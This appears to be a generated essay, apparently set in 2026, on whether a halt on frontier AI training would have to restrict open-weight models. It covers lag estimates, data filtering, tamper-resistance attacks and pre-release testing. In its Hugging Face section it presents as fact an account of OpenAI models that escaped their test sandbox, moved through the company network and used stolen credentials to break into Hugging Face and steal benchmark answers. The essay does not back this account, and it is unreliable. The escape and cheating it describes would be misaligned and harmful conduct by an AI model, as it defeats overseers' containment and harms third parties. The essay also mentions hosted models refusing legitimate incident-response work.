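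A 2026 sequel, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, similarly objects that nearly all of the defences proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assume that bad actors do not have the weights.

Halt advocates can use much of this argument, because it explains why governments could not wait until a dangerous open model was released before reacting. But the secrecy of laboratories and the difficulty of a ban don't show that anyone could do much damage with a model on a few machines. Readers of the original post raised this problem and several others.

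One commenter, who researches how to control AI systems, thought the world would be better off if the more powerful developers had aligned or controlled models, even if other people ran misaligned ones. The controlled models could help defend against attacks and compete with the others for resources and in research. That hope is reasonable without a halt, but a halt would also stop the defenders from improving their models. Their existing models might still fend off cyberattacks, but they would not stop a group from quietly working on a better training method.

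Another commenter wanted to avoid open models that can do AI research in the wild, and proposed stopping before "full ARA". ARA stands for autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to obtain computing power, copy itself to new machines and cope with attempts to shut it down. This limit would give regulators a definite ability to test for, though tests can miss abilities that later training brings out. ARA is also a different ability from doing research. Barnett notes that some models with ARA might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm. A model could also be an excellent AI researcher and have no tendency to copy itself.

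In the objection most relevant to a halt, a commenter wrote that open weights give weaker groups access to a model but "don't help with inference compute", the computing power needed to run it. Getting instructions for a weapon and some help with laboratory errors takes a trivial amount of computing power. Using the model to do AI research takes far more, because a group has to run the model and also test its ideas.

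### How much research could a few machines do?

For the machine that holds the compressed K3, QuantTrio advertises a context of about 700,000 tokens, which is the amount of text the model can process at once. If that is the total for the machine, it could run about seven copies of K3 at a time, each working with 100,000 tokens. The copies could run around the clock, but there would be far fewer of them than the thousands of technical staff at the leading AI companies.

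Testing the team's ideas would take more hardware. At the speed assumed in the treaty's notes, a cluster of 16 H100s working on nothing else could run this many tests:

| Computation per test | Time per test | Tests in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.8 hours | About 5,000 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18 hours | About 500 |
| 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days | About 50 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 73 days | 5 |

A group could learn a lot about fine-tuning this way, since even teaching Llama-3-405B to reason would take only about as much computation as one of the smallest tests. The group could also test scaffolding, which needs no training. But it could not easily experiment on K3, which is about 30 times the size of the largest model that Rahman thinks 16 H100s can train.

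New pretraining methods are harder to judge from small tests, because some of them show their full benefit only in large runs. But researchers can sometimes tell from small runs that a method's advantage will grow with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the modern design's advantage was already growing in runs so small that a cluster of 16 H100s could complete one in about two seconds. A patient group could run many small tests and extrapolate, though the pattern might not hold in a larger run.

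According to Import AI, Locus needed far more computing power to beat the human baseline. If automated researchers generally need that much, a few hidden machines are a minor threat to a halt, and most of the danger still comes from large data centres.

A group might be able to make up for a weaker model by letting it think for longer. Toby Ord raised a version of this possibility in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If AI systems come to need a lot of inference compute each time people use them, open weights would matter less, because fewer people could afford to run the models well. The same change would undermine limits on training compute, since more of a system's ability would come from computation the limits don't cover.

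Ruiloba Portilla looked for this effect in published test scores and found that longer thinking helps, but with diminishing returns. On one set of science questions, models trained with a tenth of the computation needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the others reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, although Ruiloba Portilla gives it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. Scores eventually stopped rising whatever the budget. On harder, longer, more research-like tasks, larger models tended to gain more from each extra token. A small model on a home computer therefore could not catch up just by running for longer.

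The owners of a released model could improve it by letting it think at length about many problems, keeping the best answers, and training it to produce similar answers quickly. The improved model could then tackle harder problems, starting the cycle again. Ruiloba Portilla finds that falling inference costs have made this cheaper, but the data are not enough to tell whether any laboratory has made the cycle self-sustaining. The treaty would limit the training, but it might not count the much larger amount of computation used to generate the answers.

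Thousands of people can download a released model, and only one of them has to find a useful method. That person could publish it, and everyone else could apply it without repeating the failed tests. A halt could probably hold even if a few copies of K3 were doing research on small clusters, as long as each discovery took months of large experiments. If a later open model could make important discoveries from a few hundred small tests, governments would have to control inference on machines they cannot find.

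## Are closed frontier laboratories the greater danger?

A closed laboratory will probably have a dangerous model months before anyone can download a similar one. That is a reason to stop the frontier companies and leave open weights alone, as danielms proposes.

Closed companies also have far more computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, where developers make the best open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of those developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

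Closed laboratories keep some of their strongest models for internal use, and a rule about publishing weights would not affect those models. On the view that these laboratories are the greater danger, a halt that binds a few companies removes most of the risk, and governments can deal with open-weight developers later. How long governments can wait depends on the open-closed lag, which is the time the best open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

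### Estimates of the lag

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The test is lenient, because an open model counts as caught up if it wins at least 5% of the comparisons when Epoch AI resamples the data. If the open model's score had to be higher, the lag would be six months. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

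In August 2026 Scott Alexander put the lag at about six months in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, and expected it to stay there.

Moonshot AI's launch of Kimi K3 in July had led some people to expect the lag to shrink. Caixin Global reports that K3 came third on the testing company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 beat both in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who said K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3 was at least four months behind and more likely six.

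*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different scale, Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. For each open-weight release, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open model had come out in the meantime. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release.

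### Why a lag in months can mislead

Testers have given very different lags for the same model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). On Artificial Analysis's index, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found a lag of 2.2 months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports two kinds of hacking test. The table also includes GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026.

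| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 5 months | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | About 8 months | About 6 months |
| Long simulated attack (AISI) | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |

*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail closed ones by four to six months where the questions are public, but by eight to ten months where they are private. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune their models to well-known tests.

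Long tasks also reveal weaknesses that short ones miss. K3 ranked third in the world on general tests, but CAISI (2026) and AISI found it well behind in hacking. When they asked it to build attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, it gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best closed models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

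K3 rivalled the best closed models on general benchmarks but did much worse at hacking. Some people still treated it as proof that earlier estimates had overstated how far behind China was. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) recalls that in May, ten weeks before K3 arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Because his estimate was about hacking, K3's general benchmark results don't show that it was wrong.

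K3.1 Pro is a better test of that estimate. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched a closed model from June 2026 on three new simulated networks. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was about five months, a little less than Amodei's lower figure.

The score gap measures how far the best closed model is ahead today, whereas the lag measures how long ago a closed model was at the open model's level. If closed models suddenly improve, the score gap can jump while the lag grows by only a day at a time. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 with Artificial Analysis in October 2026, three points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by early December it trailed the top closed models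 by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index. Anthropic had released the stronger Fable 5.2 in between.

The four-month lag Epoch AI found corresponded to a gap of 8 ECI points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The longer estimates are probably the better guide for a halt. AI research is long work with few published answers, so it resembles the simulated attacks and private benchmarks more than a public test. These comparisons also mostly leave out companies' unreleased models, so the lag behind the best model in existence is even longer, although outsiders cannot tell by how much.

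### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 one of those unreleased models broke into another company. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, and had reduced their tendency to refuse. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype. Their test environment had no direct internet access, and they could only install software packages through an intermediary program. OpenAI (2026) describes what they did:

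1. They found an unknown flaw in the intermediary program and exploited it.
2. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.
3. They inferred that Hugging Face, the model repository, might hold the answers to their test.
4. They used stolen credentials and further unknown flaws to run code on Hugging Face's servers, and took the answers from its database.

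OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of this to the prototype, which the company had never intended to release. OpenAI's review also found that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the same incident, and had entered a few more accounts during other tests.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI, then needed to work out what the intruder had done. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first sent the attack records to hosted frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Staff then used GLM-5.2, running on the company's own machines, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

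The incident is good evidence for the reply, because a ban on open weights would not have prevented it and would have deprived the defenders of the model they used. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that voluntary government review before release would not have helped either, because everything happened inside a private research environment before any review was due.

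But OpenAI then deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. No developer could do that with a published open-weight model of the same skill, and given the lags above, such a model could exist within a year or so. Open models can already do serious damage. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by analysing security fixes that had not yet reached users.

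### Amodei's two concerns

In late July, Amodei set out Anthropic's position on open weights. American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and many technology companies had signed a letter defending open weights.

Amodei is mainly concerned that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for lasting military superiority or for repression. Amodei considers it "irrelevant" to this danger whether they publish the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

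The secondary concern is that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. Amodei thinks open-weight models may well be riskier than closed ones in these respects. But banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about these risks, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

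Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips from China, stopping large-scale distillation of American models, and testing all sufficiently capable models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so less distillation would help its business, although Amodei denies that the aim is to protect American companies from competition.

The statement supports only part of the case for dealing with closed laboratories first. A secret military model is closed, and it would probably be more dangerous than anything its builders published. But a halt that bound only American companies would not stop it. That would take a treaty that includes China and that inspectors can verify.

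Release also matters more for a halt than Amodei implies with the word "irrelevant". The government that trained a model has it whether or not anyone releases it. Other governments, which may lack the chips to train one, get a strong model to start from only if somebody publishes or steals it. Each of them could then start another secret project that inspectors would have to find.

### If only the closed laboratories stopped

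Suppose the best open-weight models are six months behind the best closed ones, and every closed laboratory stops on the same day while open-weight developers carry on. If those developers keep advancing at the closed laboratories' old pace, they catch up after six months and then move ahead. Whatever danger the halt was meant to prevent would arrive about six months later than it otherwise would have.

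If open developers advance at some fraction s of that pace, they need

6 ÷ s months

to catch up. At half the pace they need a year. They could also go faster than before, because the closed companies' unused chips would be for rent and some of their researchers would be looking for work. At twice the old pace, open developers would need only three months. A company that had stopped closed development might even restart as an open-weight developer, if the law exempted those.

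The delay is worth less than six months of ordinary time. Alexander argues that if the closed laboratories learn to control their models, their lead gives the world time to prepare before open models become dangerous, and that their models will help with defence afterwards. AISI likewise describes open models' lag in hacking as time for defenders to prepare. If only the closed laboratories stop, that lead shrinks to nothing. Defenders could still use the models that existed when the halt began, but any better ones would have to come from the open developers.

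The comparison changes if open developers can keep up only by following closed laboratories, for example by distilling their models or copying ideas they have shown to work.

Epoch AI examines how developers with a tenth of the compute stay so close to the frontier. It guesses that distillation lets them reach broadly similar capability with several times less compute, which makes up for part of the tenfold gap. Distillation needs only modest amounts of data. DeepSeek's R1 can be distilled with around 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Copying ideas also helps, as when several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they do a lot of their own research.

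Caixin Global reports that on 22 July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to train K3, and that China's commerce ministry replied that such accusations had no factual or legal basis. The newsletter Interconnects judged that distillation had contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree", while thezvi called the model "somewhat distilled". By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot launched K3, which left little time for it to shape most of K3's training, though Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer.

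A halt on development would not immediately remove this help. Existing closed models would presumably stay in service, and open developers could keep learning from them until their own models were as capable. To slow open developers sooner, governments would also have to cut off their access to the best closed models.

The table compares these possibilities. Nobody has measured how fast open developers would progress without help, so the table uses assumed rates of half and a quarter of the old pace.

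| What open developers do after the closed laboratories stop | Time to catch up | Position after two years, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at the full old pace | 6 months | 18 months beyond the halted frontier |
| Distil until they draw level, then continue at half pace | 6 months | 9 months beyond |
| Lose access at once and continue at half pace | 12 months | 6 months beyond |
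| Lose access at once and continue at a quarter of the pace | 24 months | Level with it |

In three of these four cases, open-weight models would pass the halted frontier within about a year. Dependence on closed models therefore provides a useful delay, but the delay reaches two years only if the dependence is large and access is lost immediately.

A shortage of chips might slow open developers further. Amodei believes that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Epoch AI also doubts that developers with a tenth of the compute can compete at the frontier. Both are describing a frontier that keeps moving, but a halt would stop it. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assumed for their treaty, developers with a tenth of the compute could reach the halted frontier in about two years without new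 chips. This could take longer, because methods would probably improve more slowly once the largest laboratories had stopped.

### If both kinds of developer stopped

Halt advocates want to stop open-weight developers as well as closed laboratories. MIRI's draft treaty would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, whoever carries it out and whether or not they plan to publish the model. Open-weight developers at the frontier are well above that limit. Epoch AI's data gives 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which is older and weaker than Kimi K3. Moonshot is also a company with a known address and large computing needs, so a government could find it as easily as it could find OpenAI.

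China's government has jurisdiction over Moonshot, and, as Axios notes, American regulators cannot directly control a Chinese laboratory's release of an open-weight model. Any halt without China has this problem, and would still have it if Moonshot stopped publishing weights and sold access instead.

A halt that stopped both kinds of developer would still leave behind every model already published. With a lag of six months, the best of them would be half a year short of the point at which training stopped. An estimate quoted earlier has the effective compute of frontier pretraining growing more than tenfold a year, so half a year is worth a factor of

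√10 ≈ 3.2.

People holding the published weights would therefore need a compute-equivalent gain of a little over 3 to match the closed laboratories' last models before the halt. Many known techniques have given more than that, but the best open models already benefit from one of the broadest, reasoning training. A new method of that kind would be enough to close the gap, so the lag is a thin safety margin for a halt meant to last decades. The lag would protect the halt only if governments stopped training well before models became dangerous, so that matching those last models did not matter much.

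Closed laboratories would remain a danger after they stopped training, because their finished models would still be on their servers. If a thief copied the weights, nobody could recall them, just as Meta could not recall LLaMA after it leaked in 2023. The thief would also start about six months ahead of anyone working from a published model. An intruder at Hugging Face collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, and a similar attack on a closed laboratory might reach its weights. A government that halted frontier training would have to delete the weights or guard them for as long as the halt lasted.

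However, a thief has reasons to keep stolen weights private, whereas publishing a model gives it to everyone at once. Closed laboratories are the more urgent target because they are ahead and have most of the chips. But a halt that left out open developers would lose most of its value within about a year, unless those developers turned out to depend on closed models far more than K3 suggests.

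## Could safeguards or pre-release testing make a release compatible with a halt?

A halt that covered open-weight developers could still allow some releases. Governments could permit a release if the model's safeguards would keep working once other people had the weights, or if testers could show that the model would stay below the danger level for as long as the halt continued. Researchers have made progress on both, though mostly with the aim of preventing misuse.

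### Filtering the training data

People can train away a model's refusals because the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share. If the developer filters dangerous material out of the pretraining data, the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this protection survives tampering.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the data. For the others, a program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, a little over 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier restored harmless documents during the last stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

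The team then asked the models about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so the team removed questions that models could guess. On a harder version, in which the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

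To attack the filtered models, the team trained them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had missed. The models showed substantial resistance for 10,000 training steps, over ten times longer than safeguards added after pretraining. But this attack took only

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

about an eight-hundredth of the amount at which MIRI's draft treaty requires approval. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a short attack could continue it for thousands more steps at little extra cost. They think good data may be harder to get, because the text and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make.

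Filtered models also answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web may therefore find information its developer filtered out, although a person could use the same search tool without the model.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some safeguards are applied to a model that has already learned the dangerous material. One, circuit breaking, retrains the model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activity. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, it kept models from using a passage supplied in the prompt, which filtering the training data could not do. However, further training on ordinary encyclopedia text soon undid it. Even filtering and circuit breaking together failed when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied passages in the prompt.

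Casper and colleagues found a similar pattern across the field. Inventors of tamper-resistant methods often report that their methods withstand training on thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same methods, the best last for several hundred training steps, and the more durable ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Many people also want models without safeguards. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that users had altered to remove their safeguards.

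### Modular training

A developer who filters out virology but also wants a version for vetted laboratories has to train two models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way to get both from one training run. The work comes from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, and the method is named GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules:

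1. The developer adds small modules to every layer of the network, one for each risky subject.
2. Ordinary text trains the shared weights.
3. Virology text always trains the virology module, but changes the shared weights only some of the time.
4. Before releasing a version without virology, the developer deletes that module.

One run with four subjects gives 16 possible combinations of kept and deleted subjects. Roland and colleagues scored each result by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text equally well. In a trial on children's stories, the GRAM model averaged 0.95 on the topics it kept and scored 0.61 on a topic the researchers had deleted.

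They also trained models with 800 million weights on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did. When half the data had no subject labels, GRAM worked better than filtering, scoring 0.60 on deleted subjects compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). In models of up to 5 billion weights, removal became more effective as models grew.

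Roland and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore the knowledge using about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the number O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that no Claude model uses GRAM, and that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

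### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Moonshot AI noticed its model getting better at hacking as post-training went on. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the removal could exploit 90.5% of them within three attempts, compared with 81% for the released version. Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on the same test, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The removal therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

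This was a weaker intervention than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. K3.1 Pro was made by training K3 further, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. But much of its security skill probably came from learning to program well, since finding and exploiting a flaw takes many of the same abilities as fixing one.

Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid releases that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, 2026). This limit is relative to other companies' models, so it rises whenever closed models improve and cannot keep open models below any fixed danger level.

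### Particular knowledge and general ability

Filtering and modular training succeed when a model loses its knowledge of one subject and keeps its other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues count it as an advantage of filtering that scores outside biology did not fall. For a halt, the remaining general ability is the problem, because it makes the model useful to someone trying to build a more powerful AI.

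These safeguards could still help a halt in one way. Governments may be unable to stop people from running a released model, but they could tolerate this for longer if filtering kept the model from helping anyone make a biological weapon.

A developer might also try to remove knowledge of AI research. None of these experiments attempted it, and there are reasons to doubt that it would work. AI research draws on general programming and mathematics, and K3.1 Pro shows how much skill can survive when a developer removes only the specialised material. The model could also read about the missing methods in public papers. Removing all programming and mathematics might be more effective, but few people would want the resulting model.

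Filtering looks even less suitable for controlling how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which require no special knowledge. Filtering would probably not prevent a tendency to resist human control either.

### Problems that remain open

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safer, grouped by stage from choosing the training data to tracing models after release. The last column gives the most that solving each problem would contribute to a halt.

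| Stage | What remains unsolved | Use to a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Whether models can develop dangerous abilities from harmless text, and how to separate attack from defence in hacking | Makes some models less useful for weapons or cyberattacks |
| Training against tampering | Safeguards that survive retraining, and models that will not use harmful information they look up | Makes those limits last longer |
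| Testing altered models | Which alterations to test, and how much cheap ones can add | Shows more of what a model could become |
| Releasing in stages | How to keep part of a model private without making it slow or easy to copy | Lets the developer withdraw the model |
| Tracing models | Marks that survive alteration | Helps inspectors recognise a banned model |

Only staged release could preserve the power to recall a model. For example, a developer could publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody could run the whole model without the developer. Attackers can already reconstruct small private portions of small models, and researchers don't know how much harder this becomes with large ones. A developer could also encrypt the model so that only the developer can prepare inputs for it, but current systems handle tens of millions of weights, while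 Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

Casper and colleagues do not consider these to be open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users cannot run the full model independently. They describe them as steps towards a full release, which would end the developer's control. Under a halt, these steps could permanently replace a full release if they became practical.

The simplest kind of staged release is to offer a model as a hosted service first, which gives testers time before the weights are public. Zhipu AI (Z.ai) delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

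### Testing before release

In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Amodei proposes mandatory pre-release tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Testers would look for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei argues that testing should determine whether open models add to the risk and whether methods such as modular training can reduce it. The rule would have to apply globally, including in China, which Amodei thinks may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

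Governments can test a model quickly enough to inform a decision about release. CAISI and AISI published their preliminary findings on K3's hacking abilities on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. But neither agency had authority over Moonshot, which is based in Beijing.

Testers of open-weight models also need to examine altered versions. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends giving auditors full access to the model so that they can fine-tune it and look for the worst it could do. Casper and colleagues found that few developers followed this advice. As of March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such tests before release.

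MIRI objects that later techniques may get more out of a model than any test found, and this applies even to thorough audits. O'Brien and colleagues accept the same limit in their own work, writing that attacks like theirs give only "a lower bound" on the worst case. For a halt, governments need an upper bound, because even if an audit finds that a model cannot do AI research, they still need to know whether anyone could teach it to do so before the halt ends.

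Even an accurate release test can give a poor idea of what a model's weights will become with further training. K3, for example, trailed well behind the best closed models in July's hacking tests. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the October model as the same K3 with substantially more post-training, and that version more than doubled K3's score on Moonshot's own hacking test.

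But Moonshot is a large company with plenty of chips, and it has not published how much compute the extra training took. MIRI's draft treaty would have banned that training if it took more than 10²³ FLOP. The example shows that old weights could be improved a lot, but not that a hidden group could have done the same.

Halt advocates would also find Amodei's list of risks incomplete, because a model could pass tests for hacking, biology and alignment while being very good at AI research. They would want testers to measure that ability too, and to reject some models that had done nothing dangerous in any test.

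### How large would a safety margin have to be?

Regulators could allow for later gains with a buffer of the kind Davidson and colleagues recommended, approving only models that are well below the danger level. One way to set its size would be to express capability as effective pretraining compute:

1. Choose the danger level, D.
2. Measure the model's level, C, after applying the best known fine-tuning, scaffolding and extra inference.
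3. Decide how many years, t, the halt should last.
4. Estimate g, the factor by which people outside licensed facilities could improve the model each year.
5. Add an allowance, u, for one unexpected breakthrough.

Regulators would then approve the release only if

C ≤ D ÷ (u × gᵗ).

Suppose the halt should last ten years and that u is 10, roughly the gain from teaching models to reason. Suppose also that the danger level is two years of progress beyond today's best closed models, at the earlier estimate of tenfold growth a year. The answer then depends on g. In the table, a g of 1.1 represents a halt that almost stops improvement, 1.5 is Rahman's assumption for software progress under the treaty, and 3 is Anthropic's informal estimate for gains after pretraining.

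| Yearly gain, g | Required margin | The same in years of frontier progress | Newest model that regulators could approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 26 times | 1.4 | Any current model |
| 1.5 times | 580 times | 2.8 | About nine months behind today's best closed models |
| 3 times | 590,000 times | 5.8 | Level with closed models of early 2023 |

At 1.1, developers could publish everything that exists today. At 1.5, the best open-weight models would narrowly fail under most estimates of the lag. At 3, regulators would have to reject every leading open-weight model from DeepSeek's R1 onwards.

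The margin therefore only partly answers MIRI's objection. It gives regulators a way to act even though tests cannot foresee later methods, but regulators would have to guess the most important numbers. Nobody knows where the danger level is. Rahman's figure is about training new models, Anthropic's is for an industry working at full speed, and a breakthrough could bring a gain of more than a factor of 10. The gain also differs between tasks, so a margin that is ample for hacking might be too small for AI research.

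The calculation does show that the margin depends heavily on enforcement. A government that could limit both chips and research could safely allow much more than one that could limit neither. A government would not know how well its enforcement worked until the halt had been running for some time, and it could not take back a model it had approved too soon. It would therefore have reason to begin with a large margin, then reduce it and approve models it had withheld if people made little progress with old weights.

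## What would a halt lose by restricting open weights, and must it do so?

Regulators who began a halt with a large safety margin would have to reject most of today's leading open-weight models. People use those models for many purposes unrelated to building a superintelligence, so rejecting them would mean losing some benefits. Whether a halt requires that loss depends on how much a ban on release would add to limits on chips and training, which would already stop most new models, open or closed.

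### What the July 2026 letter defends

*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes reports that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. The industry replied on 24 July with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

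Many signatories would profit from open-weight models. Forlini points out that Nvidia sells the chips these models run on, and that companies such as Replit, which build products on other firms' models, want those models to be cheap. The letter could still be right, but the signatories' financial interest is a reason to compare its claims with those of Kapoor and colleagues, who described most of the same benefits in 2024 and attached conditions to them.

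The letter argues that outside researchers can examine open models, find their flaws and develop safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues agree that some research on safety and on the inner workings of models requires the weights. Closed developers also regularly retire old models, which prevents other scientists from repeating experiments. Their safety filters can block legitimate studies, such as simulations of toxic behaviour online. But researchers who want to trace a model's biases to their source also need the training data, which most open-weight developers do not release.

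Halt advocates concede much of this. MIRI (2024) told the NTIA that limiting access to weights carries its own risks, because outsiders use them for essential safety research. It proposed that the government fund limited access to the internals of more powerful models, perhaps through the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power. Researchers could then study a model without being able to copy it. They would still need permission, though, and a developer might be slow to give it to a critic.

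Privacy and local control are harder to replace. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company, and it can count on keeping the model. In June 2026, Forlini writes, the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for a time, citing security concerns. Customers who had built products on those models had no copies to run. A halt advocate would see this as proof that governments can withdraw a hosted model.

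Open models also let companies compete without paying for pretraining. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 family would have cost about $6 million at 2024 prices, and frontier models now cost far more. Replit's president told Forlini that Chinese models put welcome pressure on prices. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models do much to reduce concentration in the chip and cloud markets.

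The letter calls closed models "single points of failure", since many organisations depend on a few providers. Popular open models can create a similar problem. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a flaw in a widely used open model spreads to everything people build on it.

Hugging Face is a good example for the letter's argument about defence, because it used an open model to investigate its July break-in after hosted models refused to help. Amodei answers that wide access may help attackers at least as much as defenders. Scher and colleagues add that even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the advantage until defenders have secured the important systems.

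A halt would let people keep the open models they already have. The hospital and a security team could both continue using Kimi K3, although it would become less useful to them as medicine and software changed. Safety researchers would probably lose the most, because they want to study the most capable models, and those would be closed models from just before the halt.

### Why marginal risk fits misuse better than a halt

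Defenders of open weights often ask how much danger a release adds to what exists already. Kapoor and colleagues call this the marginal risk, and set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
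5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

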